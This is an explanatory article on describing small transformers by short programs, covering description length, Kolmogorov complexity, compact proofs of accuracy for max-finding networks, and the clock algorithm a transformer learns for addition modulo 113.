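# Short programs recovered from or compiled into transformer weights

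## Weights, answer tables and programs as descriptions of a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and returns a score for each possible output symbol. Large language models are transformers, and so are many smaller networks that researchers train on a single task, such as adding two numbers or finding the largest number in a list. What a transformer computes depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A small transformer has thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions.

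Some transformers compute functions that a few lines of code can state. Researchers obtain a recovered program by training a network in the ordinary way and then analysing its weights or activations until they can write down a program that does the same thing. A compiled program is one they write first and then translate into weights without training, often using RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Either way, the weights and the program describe the same behaviour at very different lengths. How much the lengths differ depends on what one counts.

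### The parts of a transformer

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as keeping a running total at each position in its input. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single digits or signs in a small network. The token embedding is a table with one row of numbers for each possible token. Each input token's row becomes the starting value of a vector at that token's position, called the residual stream, and every later part of the network adds to that vector.

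An attention head moves information between positions using four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. The head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by the query matrix to get a query, and the residual stream at each position up to and including that one by the key matrix to get a key. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's width, gives one number per position. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their total, giving proportions that sum to 1. The head mixes the residual streams in those proportions, passes the mixture through the value and output matrices, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

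A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back to the residual stream. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the network's answer.

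### One small network, described three ways

A transformer can add two bits modulo 2, so that 0 + 1 gives 1 and 1 + 1 gives 0, with a residual stream one number wide, one attention head and one neuron in its MLP layer. Its input is the two bits followed by an equals sign, and it outputs the answer at the equals sign.

| Part | Weights |
|---|---|
| Token embedding | "0" is 0, "1" is 1, "=" is 0 |
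| Attention head | query 0, key 0, value 3, output 1 |
| MLP layer | input 1, bias −1, output −2 |
| Output scores | for "0": weight −1, bias 1; for "1": weight 1, bias 0 |

Because the query weight is zero, each of the three positions gets one third of the attention. The value weight of 3 cancels this factor, so the head adds the sum of the two bits, *s*, to the residual stream at the equals sign. The MLP layer then subtracts 2 × ReLU(*s* − 1), which is zero unless both bits are 1. Sums of 0, 1 and 2 therefore become 0, 1 and 0. The scores for "0" and "1" are 1 and 0 when *s* is 0 or 2, and 0 and 1 when *s* is 1.

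The most literal description of this network is the list of its 14 weights, which take up 448 bits at 32 bits each. This total, the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, is the raw weight length.

Another description is an answer table, which lists the network's answer to every possible input and leaves out its internals. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that map *n* bits to one bit this way, putting the 2ⁿ possible inputs in a fixed order and writing the answers in a row. For the toy network, with inputs ordered 00, 01, 10, 11, the answer table is 0110, which takes 4 bits. In general, a table for *N* inputs with *C* possible answers takes *N* × log₂*C* bits.

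The remaining option is a program, and the Python expression `(a+b)%2` is enough. Its seven characters take 56 bits at the 8 bits per character of an ordinary text file. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) gives the general conversion, which is the number of characters times the logarithm of the alphabet's size. An alphabet of only the 95 printable characters gives about 46 bits.

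So for two bits the table is much shorter than the program. For the same task on 20 bits (is the number of 1s odd?), the answer table takes 1,048,576 bits, while `sum(x)%2` takes 64 and also works for 21 bits. The answer table is still the baseline for judging any program, since a network with few possible inputs has a short table whatever it computes. Some of the networks that Mingard and colleagues sampled took 7-bit inputs and had ten layers of width 40, with more than ten thousand weights, or over 320,000 bits at 32 bits each. Their answer tables were only 128 bits long, a gap that the small number of inputs explains without any clever program.

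### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced independently in the 1960s, is the ideal version of "length of the shortest program". For a string *x*, it is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that prints *x* and stops. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, use the matching definition for a function *f*, in which K(*f*) is the length of the shortest program that returns *f*(*x*) for every input *x*.

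The choice of fixed language in the definition matters little for long objects. Suppose the shortest Python program for some string has length *L*. A programmer can write a Python interpreter in LISP and append the Python program. The result is a LISP program that produces the same string, and its length is *L* plus the length of the interpreter. The interpreter is the same for every string, so the LISP complexity exceeds the Python complexity by at most a constant. The same argument works in the other direction, and the general result is called the invariance theorem. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, remarks that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

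The programs at issue here are short, however. Kolmogorov, in a passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, supposed that the complexities given by reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is small relative to the text of *War and Peace*, his example, but larger than the whole of `sum(x)%2`, which is 64 bits long. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) adds that for any sequence, some machine makes that sequence minimally complex. The same is true of functions. A language with a one-character instruction for "add modulo 113" would give that function a very short program, but only by moving the code for it into the interpreter.

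The difference between a recovered program of 60 bits and one of 300 therefore means little. The comparison with the weights still holds when their raw length is in the millions of bits, because a few hundred bits either way make little difference. For the 14-weight toy, a few hundred bits matter a great deal, so the gap between 448 bits and 56 means almost nothing.

A deeper difficulty is that no algorithm computes K. Bédard proves this by contradiction. Suppose some program *M* did compute K. Another program could then run *M* on one string after another until it found a string whose complexity exceeds a chosen number *B*, and print that string. This second program consists of *M*, a few fixed instructions and the number *B*, which takes about 2 log₂*B* bits to write down. For large *B*, the program is shorter than *B* bits, yet it prints a string that, if *M* is correct, no program that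 short can print.

K can still be bounded from above. Any program that gives the right outputs proves that K is at most that program's length. A program that simply contains the answer table always provides a first bound, and a shorter program may be found later. For lower bounds, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff set out Chaitin's theorem that a formal system with true axioms can prove "the complexity of *x* is at least *n*" only up to some fixed value of *n*, however complex *x* may be. The practical measure is therefore the function description length, which is the length of the shortest *known* program that gives the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Failing to find a short program does little to show that none exists, although a counting argument shows that most functions have none.

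### Answers and scores

"The network's outputs" can mean the answer function, which maps an input to the token with the highest score, or the logit function, which maps an input to the full list of scores. The size of the answer differs greatly between the two.

In the toy network, a program for the logit function is about as simple as a program for the answers, because the weights are round numbers. Training would not produce such round numbers. Suppose it had given output weights of −1.37 for "0" and 0.82 for "1", with biases of 1.05 and 0.11. The scores would then be 1.05 and 0.11 when the bits are equal, and −0.32 and 0.93 when they differ. `(a+b)%2` would still give every answer, but a program for the logit function would also have to produce those four decimals. With a little noise in the other weights, it would have to produce eight unrelated scores, two for each of the four inputs,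 with all their digits.

Researchers use both conventions. Mingard and colleagues identify a network's function by the labels it gives after thresholding, which is the answer function. Shaw and colleagues define K(*f*) for the map to logits, which they take to be rational numbers because real networks have finite precision. The choice matters for tasks that depend on the probabilities. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that a model's top-scoring predictions can be 100% accurate while its probabilities are wrong, so they call a network correct only if its whole output distribution matches the true one.

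### Two lengths for the weights

The other side of the comparison is ambiguous too. Raw weight length measures how much memory the weights occupy, not how much information they contain. All 14 weights of the toy network lie between −4 and 3, so they can be written exactly in 3 bits each, for a total of 42 bits instead of 448, plus a short statement of the code. The weight description length is the length of the shortest known description from which every weight can be rebuilt exactly.

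The weights of large language models can also be compressed, though less dramatically. *ZipServ* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined models stored in a common 16-bit format that gives each weight 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent and 7 for its leading digits. The exponents cluster so tightly that their 8 bits carry only 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information, so each weight needs only about 10.6 bits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar saving, again with every weight recovered exactly. This reduces a model with eight billion parameters from 128 billion bits to roughly 85 billion, which is useful to engineers but barely narrows a gap of several orders of magnitude.

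The weights may have a much shorter description based on how they were trained rather than on patterns in their final values. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sender and a receiver who share the network's architecture, its starting weights, the training procedure and the training inputs. Once the receiver has the labels, he can repeat the training and get the same weights, so the sender doesn't need to transmit any parameters. If the network was trained on a task with a simple rule, a short program can generate the labels. A script of a few thousand characters that generates the examples, fixes the random seed and runs the training is then a complete description of the weights, provided that the arithmetic repeats bit for bit and the software libraries count as part of the language. This description might take tens of thousands of bits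 instead of tens of millions.

The weight description can be shorter than the function description by at most a constant. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses the standard argument that a fixed-size simulator, together with a description of the weights, is itself a program for the function. There is no such limit on how much longer the weight description can be, because weights can contain information that never affects an output. In the toy network, the query weight is zero, so the key weight could be any 32-bit number, including one that encodes a four-letter password. Abudy and colleagues make the same point with a whole corpus encoded in one weight.

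Every transformer has slack that is less artificial. Doubling the toy's value weight and halving its output weight, for example, leaves its function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues such changes, which include reordering the neurons of an MLP layer and applying any invertible matrix to a head's queries while compensating in its keys. Specifying the order of 512 neurons takes about 3,875 bits, none of which affect the function. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for values and outputs, and notes that some ways of encoding position restrict these changes.

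In theory, transformers need not be this wasteful. Musat studies looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, with weights of fixed precision. The smallest weight norm needed to compute a function *f*, in suitable units, approaches K(*f*)/log₂K(*f*) as *f* gets more complex. Each nonzero weight then carries about log₂K(*f*) bits, nearly all of them in its position. So for this architecture, a large gap is a property of the particular weights that training or a compiler produced.

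### What a claimed match has to specify

The claim "this network is really just that program" leaves open, among other things, whether the program reproduces the network's answers or its logits.

It also leaves open which inputs are covered. Shaw and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and set the weights of another by hand, using a compiler. Both got every training example right, so they have the same answer function on those inputs. On inputs beyond the training range, which included longer strings, the hand-set network's accuracy stayed at 100% and the trained one's fell to 60.4%, not far above guessing. The program `sum(x)%2` therefore describes the hand-set network on every input tested, but describes the trained one only on inputs that network answers correctly. Shaw and colleagues also measured the description length of the weights,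 counting fewer bits for weights that need less precision, and got 2.8 million bits for the trained network and 870 for the hand-set one.

Researchers usually measure how closely a program matches a network by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. This differs from the network's accuracy on its task, since a program that describes a faulty network has to reproduce the faults. On the 20-bit version of the task, a 99% match leaves about 10,500 exceptions. If they follow no pattern, listing them takes about 85,000 bits, on top of the 64 for the program. Researchers can check every input when the set is small enough, and otherwise they estimate match accuracy from a sample.

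Any statement of a gap should specify which weight length it uses. Raw weight length is a plain count, so subtracting the length of an exact program from it gives the minimum gap, because a shorter program could only widen it. Weight description length and program length are both the best anyone has found so far, so the true gap between them could be larger or smaller.

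## Transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers

The Python call `max(x)` returns the largest number in the list `x`. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to do the same for lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, then tried to prove from the weights how often each network is right (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024).

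Each network has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. Each of its 64 tokens stands for one number, and its residual stream has 32 dimensions. The network adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding, and its answer is the top-scoring token at the last position. Training took less than an hour on one processor and used 384,000 random lists, under 2.5% of the 16,777,216 possible ones. Over all possible lists, the networks are right 99.92% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across networks.

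### Weights, answer table and program

The embedding and unembedding matrices have 2,048 weights each, the head's four matrices have 1,024 each, and the position vectors have 128 in total.

| Description | Size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8,320 numbers of 32 bits | 266,240 |
| Answer table | 16,777,216 answers of 6 bits | 100,663,296 |
| `max(x)` | 6 characters of 8 bits | 48 |

The answer table is 378 times longer than the weights, whereas for Mingard and colleagues' 7-bit networks the table was far shorter than the weights. Weights of this length can't hold an arbitrary table of this size, so the network has to use some regularity in the task. For 20 numbers instead of four, a network of the same width needs only 512 more weights, while the table grows to 2¹²⁰ entries and the program stays at six characters.

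The raw weights are about 5,500 times as long as `max(x)`, but the program matches the network only approximately. Because `max(x)` is always right, it differs from the network wherever the network makes a mistake. At the average network accuracy of 99.92%, that happens on about 13,400 lists. If these exceptions followed no pattern, it would take about 157,000 bits to identify the lists and up to 80,000 more to give the network's wrong answers. The total, about 238,000 bits, is only a tenth less than the raw weights. Some networks make far fewer errors than average, so their lists of exceptions are much shorter. A script that repeats the training would probably be shorter still and would reproduce every mistake, but it would not explain them.

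### How the head finds the maximum

Because the model has only one attention layer, its output scores are the sum of two contributions. One comes directly from the last token through the embedding and unembedding matrices, and the other comes from the attention head. Gross and colleagues multiplied the matrices along each path to get tables they could inspect.

The first table gives the attention score, before the softmax, for each combination of 64 possible last tokens (rows) and 64 possible attended tokens (columns). A singular value decomposition splits such a table into a sum of layers, each of which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers and scaled by a factor called the singular value. In these networks the first singular value is about 7,800 and the second about 13, so one layer accounts for nearly the whole table. Its column is almost constant, so the last token hardly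 affects which tokens the head attends to. Its row rises steadily with the attended token, and each increase of 1 in that token adds 1.236 on average to the score that enters the softmax.

The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a number gets *e*^1.236, or about 3.44, times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the list 40, 37, 12, 5, the number 40 gets about 98% of the attention. In 40, 39, 39, 39, it gets only 53%, because the three 39s share the rest.

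Each row of the second table gives one token's contribution to the 64 output scores when the head attends to it. For every token above about 6 or 7, the largest contribution is to that token's own score, and it exceeds the average of the others by about 21.7, so the head copies what it attends to. Copying is unreliable for the smallest tokens, but this reduces accuracy only slightly, since only 2,401 of the 16.8 million lists consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. A training run would have included about 55 of them.

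The remaining parts matter much less. Entries in the direct route from the last token have an average size of about 2.5. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention score that depends on position, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

This mechanism is a soft version of `max(x)` that never compares two numbers. The network averages the tokens' contributions with weights that grow exponentially with the size of the number, so the largest number usually dominates the average.

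### Certifying accuracy from the weights

The analysis so far rests on inspecting tables and averages. A compact proof turns it into a guarantee that the network is right on at least a fraction *b* of all inputs. The first part of the proof is a mathematical argument that a certain procedure, applied to any network of this design, returns a number no greater than that network's true accuracy. The second part is the record of running the procedure on one network's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the procedure.

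Two proofs require no understanding of the network. One gives a lower bound of 0% on accuracy, which takes no work and is useless. The other, the brute-force proof, runs the network on every input to find its exact accuracy, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. Gross and colleagues built 102 procedures in all. The table shows a selection, with operations and dimensions rounded to powers of two.

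| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention table reduced to its main layers | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Same, with a cheaper bound on the rest of that table | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

The cubic proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. If the network handles certain extreme lists correctly, it must also handle the mixtures between them. An extreme list contains at most three different numbers (the maximum, the last number and one other), so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, whatever the length of the list. To certify 12, 31, 50, 7, the procedure checks lists that have 50 as their maximum, end in 7, and use at most one more of the original numbers, assuming the least favourable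 order. It can compute the tables once and reuse them for every case.

The saving in computation is largest for longer lists. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and certifies an accuracy of at least 88.4%. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%.

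A sub-cubic proof can't examine every combination of three numbers, so it relies on more of the network's mechanism. The attention a number receives rises steadily with its size and hardly depends on the last number in the list. Once the maximum exceeds the other numbers by a large enough margin, typically between 1 and 5, the proof can therefore treat all the others as if they were the worst one. It counts lists with a smaller margin as errors, even though the network gets most of them right. These lists alone make up about 6.9% of the total for the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely.

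The procedure also loses accuracy when it separately bounds two contributions that depend on the same token. The worst case for one may require the token to be 10 and the worst case for the other may require it to be 60, which is impossible in a real list. Moving the average of one contribution into the other before taking the worst cases partly fixes this. Without this step, the bound drops from 0.702 to 0.349.

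Unexplained dimensionality, the last column, measures how much of the network a proof treats as a black box. It counts the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof uses three 64-by-64 tables and two small ones for position, which together contain 12,800 numbers, consistent with the reported 2¹⁴. This is more than the network's 8,320 weights, because the tables are products of narrower matrices, so unexplained dimensionality is not a description length. Replacing the attention table with its main layers reduces the count to about 2¹², the size of one 64-by-64 table. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the copying table with little computation, partly, they say, because they don't understand how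 the narrower matrices implement copying.

Across all the procedures, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and so reflect more understanding of the network, but they also tend to give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to lossy compression, since a simplified account of the network leaves out details that affect some answers. Among proofs of the same type, the bound is tighter for networks whose attention table is closer to a single layer, as expected if a more faithful account gives a better proof.

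None of these guarantees accounts for rounding errors, which Gross and colleagues left to future work. The mathematical argument assumes exact real numbers, but the computer uses 32-bit approximations.

### A short program and a short proof

The length of `max(x)` depends only on the function, but a proof about the network has to show that none of its 8,320 weights spoils the result. Even the sub-cubic proofs take about 2²¹ operations, or roughly 250 per weight, and they certify a lower accuracy than the network achieves. Checking the six-character program `max(x)` against the network on every input amounts to the brute-force proof.

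Two networks can therefore have the same function description length and very different proof lengths. Program obfuscation could produce an extreme case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a recent essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, notes that most cryptographers believe a strong form of obfuscation is possible. It would scramble an algorithm so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. Applied to weights, it could produce a network that computes `max(x)` but reveals nothing an analyst could use to shorten the proof. The essay proposes watching structure form during training instead of looking for it in the finished weights.

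### Why leftover weights weaken the bound

Ordinary training produces a milder version of this problem. The attention table is the product of four matrices: the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. Gross and colleagues removed the one or two main layers from each, and the remainders looked like noise, with entries close to normally distributed. They then needed a limit on how much these remainders could change the attention scores.

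For the network examined most closely, multiplying out the four leftover matrices gives a largest difference within any row of 1.85. Increasing the token by one step is worth about 7 in the same units, so the true disturbance is about a quarter of a step and nearly harmless. The shorter proofs are meant to avoid this full multiplication, but the bounds that take less computation are all looser. The best of them gives 5.67, or about four-fifths of a step. Multiplying together the largest singular values of the four matrices gives about 43, or six steps. A method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights gives 97, or 14 steps, and this type of bound is why certified accuracy falls to 0.316 in the last row of the table. The crudest method, which uses only the overall size of each matrix, gives 2,732, or about 390 steps, while the whole vocabulary spans 63.

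The limits are loose because a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. If the errors in one matrix lined up exactly with those in the next, they would reinforce each other at every multiplication. In the actual network the errors mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues know of no short argument that they must. They suspect that for many networks there is no such argument that people could follow.

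ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper in 2024, concludes from this that provable guarantees for large networks are not a workable long-term goal. Proving that something lacks structure is hard even in pure mathematics. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed, though a tenth is clearly the best guess for the share of zeros. ARC proposes to reason about networks in the same way, treating the unexplained parts as unrelated until someone points out a pattern. Its estimate for the largest-number network came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did, but unlike them it can be too high or too low.

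The leftover matrices in this network aren't pure noise. When Gross and colleagues replaced their entries with random ones, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the real value of 1.85 is unusually high. They suggest that errors are larger for large tokens because close runners-up are rarer there, so a little noise matters less. Assuming randomness would have underestimated the disturbance by about 30%, whereas the worst-case limits overestimate it by factors of 3 to nearly 1,500. The assumption is clearly more accurate for this network, but it would be less reliable if somebody had deliberately hidden a pattern in the weights.

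ARC also measures the quality of an explanation in bits, by adding the free choices in the explanation to the surprise that remains after it. Its example is an eight-input circuit of logic gates that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the 256 identical outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other reduces it to 23. This method is close to counting a program together with its exceptions, and it scores vague and precise explanations on the same scale.

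The estimates have since improved for networks without structure. According to the ARC essay, ARC now has an algorithm that estimates an MLP's average output from its weights more efficiently than sampling does, averaged over random choices of the weights. Trained weights are harder, and according to the same essay, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure in this way.

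### Proof length as a test of explanations

If a better explanation allows a shorter proof or a tighter bound, researchers can use proofs to choose between rival explanations of the same network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried this in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), using networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two permutations of five objects. Earlier researchers had published two accounts of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues proposed a third, and wrote one verification procedure based on it and another based on one of the earlier accounts. Related work applied compact proofs to the MLP layers of modular addition networks.

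Wu and colleagues ran both procedures on 100 trained networks. The procedure based on the earlier account certified 0% accuracy every time. The one based on the new account took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for brute force, and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. For most of the others it certified nothing. The researchers examined these failures and found that many of the networks departed from the proposed mechanism, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires.

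A more common test is to alter parts of a network and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Wu and colleagues took the alterations that had been used to support the earlier account and applied them to a network where that account could not hold, and the results still supported it. A tight bound is harder to get by accident than such results. A useless bound proves much less than a tight one, because someone has to translate an informal explanation into a procedure and may do it badly. The earlier account does describe real features of the weights, and Wu and colleagues allow that its 0% may partly reflect their own unnecessarily pessimistic choices.

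Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with three other ways of explaining networks. They judge compact proofs promising because they take many of the criteria into account, though Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs, so the verdict isn't entirely independent. They distinguish three measures of simplicity (the number of entities an explanation mentions, its description length and its Kolmogorov complexity) and point out that different measures can rank explanations differently. The number of operations in a proof is another measure, and the permutation networks show why it should be reported with the bound the proof certifies, since a proof that certifies 0% can be arbitrarily short.

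Extending the method to language models has been difficult, partly because researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate the proofs automatically. It starts from a crosscoder, a tool trained to approximate a network's activations at many layers as combinations of a shared set of features. The proof then tracks the approximation error from layer to layer. At each layer, it multiplies the accumulated error by the largest factor by which the layer could stretch it, then adds the layer's own new error. Errors compounded in the same way in the largest-number networks and loosened their bounds, but here they compound over many more layers. In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the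 whole model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automated verifiers on image-recognition networks to find a small set of components that provably agrees with the full network. This guarantee is narrower than the bounds for the largest-number networks because it covers only a continuous region of inputs, while those bounds cover every list the network can receive.

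## A transformer trained on addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock face with 113 hours. For example, 70 plus 60 is 130, which wraps round to 17. The Python expression `(a+b)%113` gives the answer for any pair. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task, analysed its weights and found that it adds by rotating points around circles (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023).

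The network has one layer, with four attention heads and a 512-neuron MLP, and its residual stream is 128 numbers wide. It reads three tokens (*a*, *b* and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. Of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, Nanda and colleagues used 30%, or about 3,830, for training and the rest for testing. Each of the 40,000 training steps used every training pair, so one step was one epoch. Training lowered the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the right answer. It also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss.

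The trained network's test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, low enough to show that it gets every test pair right. If it got a pair wrong, it would have given the right answer a probability of at most one half, and that pair alone would add at least 0.69 to the summed loss. The summed loss over all of the test pairs, about 8,900, is only 0.002. The network also gets every training pair right, so `(a+b)%113` matches it on all 12,769 inputs, with none of the exceptions that lengthened the description of the largest-number networks.

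### Adding by rotation

The algorithm places the numbers 0 to 112 on a circle. It puts the number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Increasing *a* by 1 turns the point by *k*/113 of a full circle. Increasing it by 113 makes *k* full turns and returns the point to the same place, so reducing the sum modulo 113 needs no separate step. The network adds two numbers by adding their angles.

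1. The embedding turns *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). This takes no calculation, because the embedding is a table that can hold any values for its 113 numbers.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
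3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). Since cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants for a given *c*, they can be weights, and this step is a weighted sum.
4. The output weights also add up the results for several frequencies to give the score for *c*.

The cosine in the third step equals 1 when *c* is the right answer and is smaller for every other candidate. Nanda and colleagues named this procedure Fourier multiplication, and later researchers call it the clock algorithm. Their network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

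For 70 + 60 at frequency 14, the number 70 lies 76/113 of the way round the circle (14 × 70 = 980, which leaves 76 after division by 113), where the cosine is −0.468 and the sine is −0.884. The number 60 lies 49/113 of the way round, with cosine −0.914 and sine 0.405. The first identity gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786 for the cosine of the sum, and the second gives 0.619 for the sine. These are the coordinates of the point 12/113 of the way round, where frequency 14 places the number 17.

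A single frequency could identify the answer, but only by a tiny margin. At frequency 14, moving 8 steps makes almost exactly one full turn, so the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The other frequencies widen this gap, as the scores for four candidates show.

| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
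| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Among the wrong answers, 33 and 1 tie for the highest score, each 16 steps from the right answer. The table weights the five waves equally, but in the trained network the waves at frequencies 42 and 52 are about 1.5 times as large as the other three. With those sizes, a different wrong answer comes second, but it still scores only about half as much as the right answer.

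### How the network multiplies

The second step multiplies waves in *a* by waves in *b*. This is the hard part for a transformer, because a weight matrix can only add up its inputs in fixed proportions.

The attention heads do some of the multiplication. At the equals sign, each head puts almost no attention on the equals sign itself, so it divides its attention between *a* and *b*. The share on *a* is approximately one half plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. The head multiplies these shares by vectors that also contain waves, so the result includes products of waves. Two of the four heads work this way at one frequency each, while the other two mostly amplify the embedding.

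The MLP does the remaining computation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this works in a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, trained on addition modulo 23. If a neuron receives cos *x* + cos *y* and squares it, the result contains 2 cos *x* cos *y*, which is the product needed. A ReLU neuron doesn't square its input *z*, but ReLU(*z*) = (*z* + |*z*|)/2, and |*z*|, like *z*², has the same value for *z* and −*z*. He and colleagues replaced ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |*z*| or *z*². With *z* or *z*³, which change sign with *z*, it fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers.

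### Evidence that the trained network works this way

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence. The first is that the network uses few frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus a sine and a cosine at each of 56 frequencies. A network that treated the numbers 0 to 112 as unrelated labels would have an embedding spread over all 56. In the trained network's embedding, only six frequencies have a noticeable size, and only five of those matter in later parts of the network. The logits, as functions of *a* and *b*, could have 12,769 Fourier components, but only 20 are significant, four for each of the five key frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found the same pattern for addition modulo 97. Five frequencies held 98.5% of the squared size of a transformer's embedding, compared with about 75% for two networks without attention.

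The map from neurons to logits provides a second line of evidence. The route that bypasses the MLP has little effect on the output, so Nanda and colleagues multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix to get a single 113-by-512 matrix. It could have up to 113 independent directions, but it is close to rank 10, meaning that ten directions nearly suffice. A sine and a cosine for each key frequency reproduce the matrix with an error under 0.55% of its overall size. Along those ten directions, the neurons' activations closely follow cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)), which explain between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance across inputs.

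Individual neurons also fit the account, though less neatly. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of waves at a single frequency and products of those waves explains over 85% of the variance. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the first write-up of this work, Nanda acknowledges that some details of the model were never fully understood.

The last line of evidence is ablation, which means removing or replacing parts of the network.

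| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

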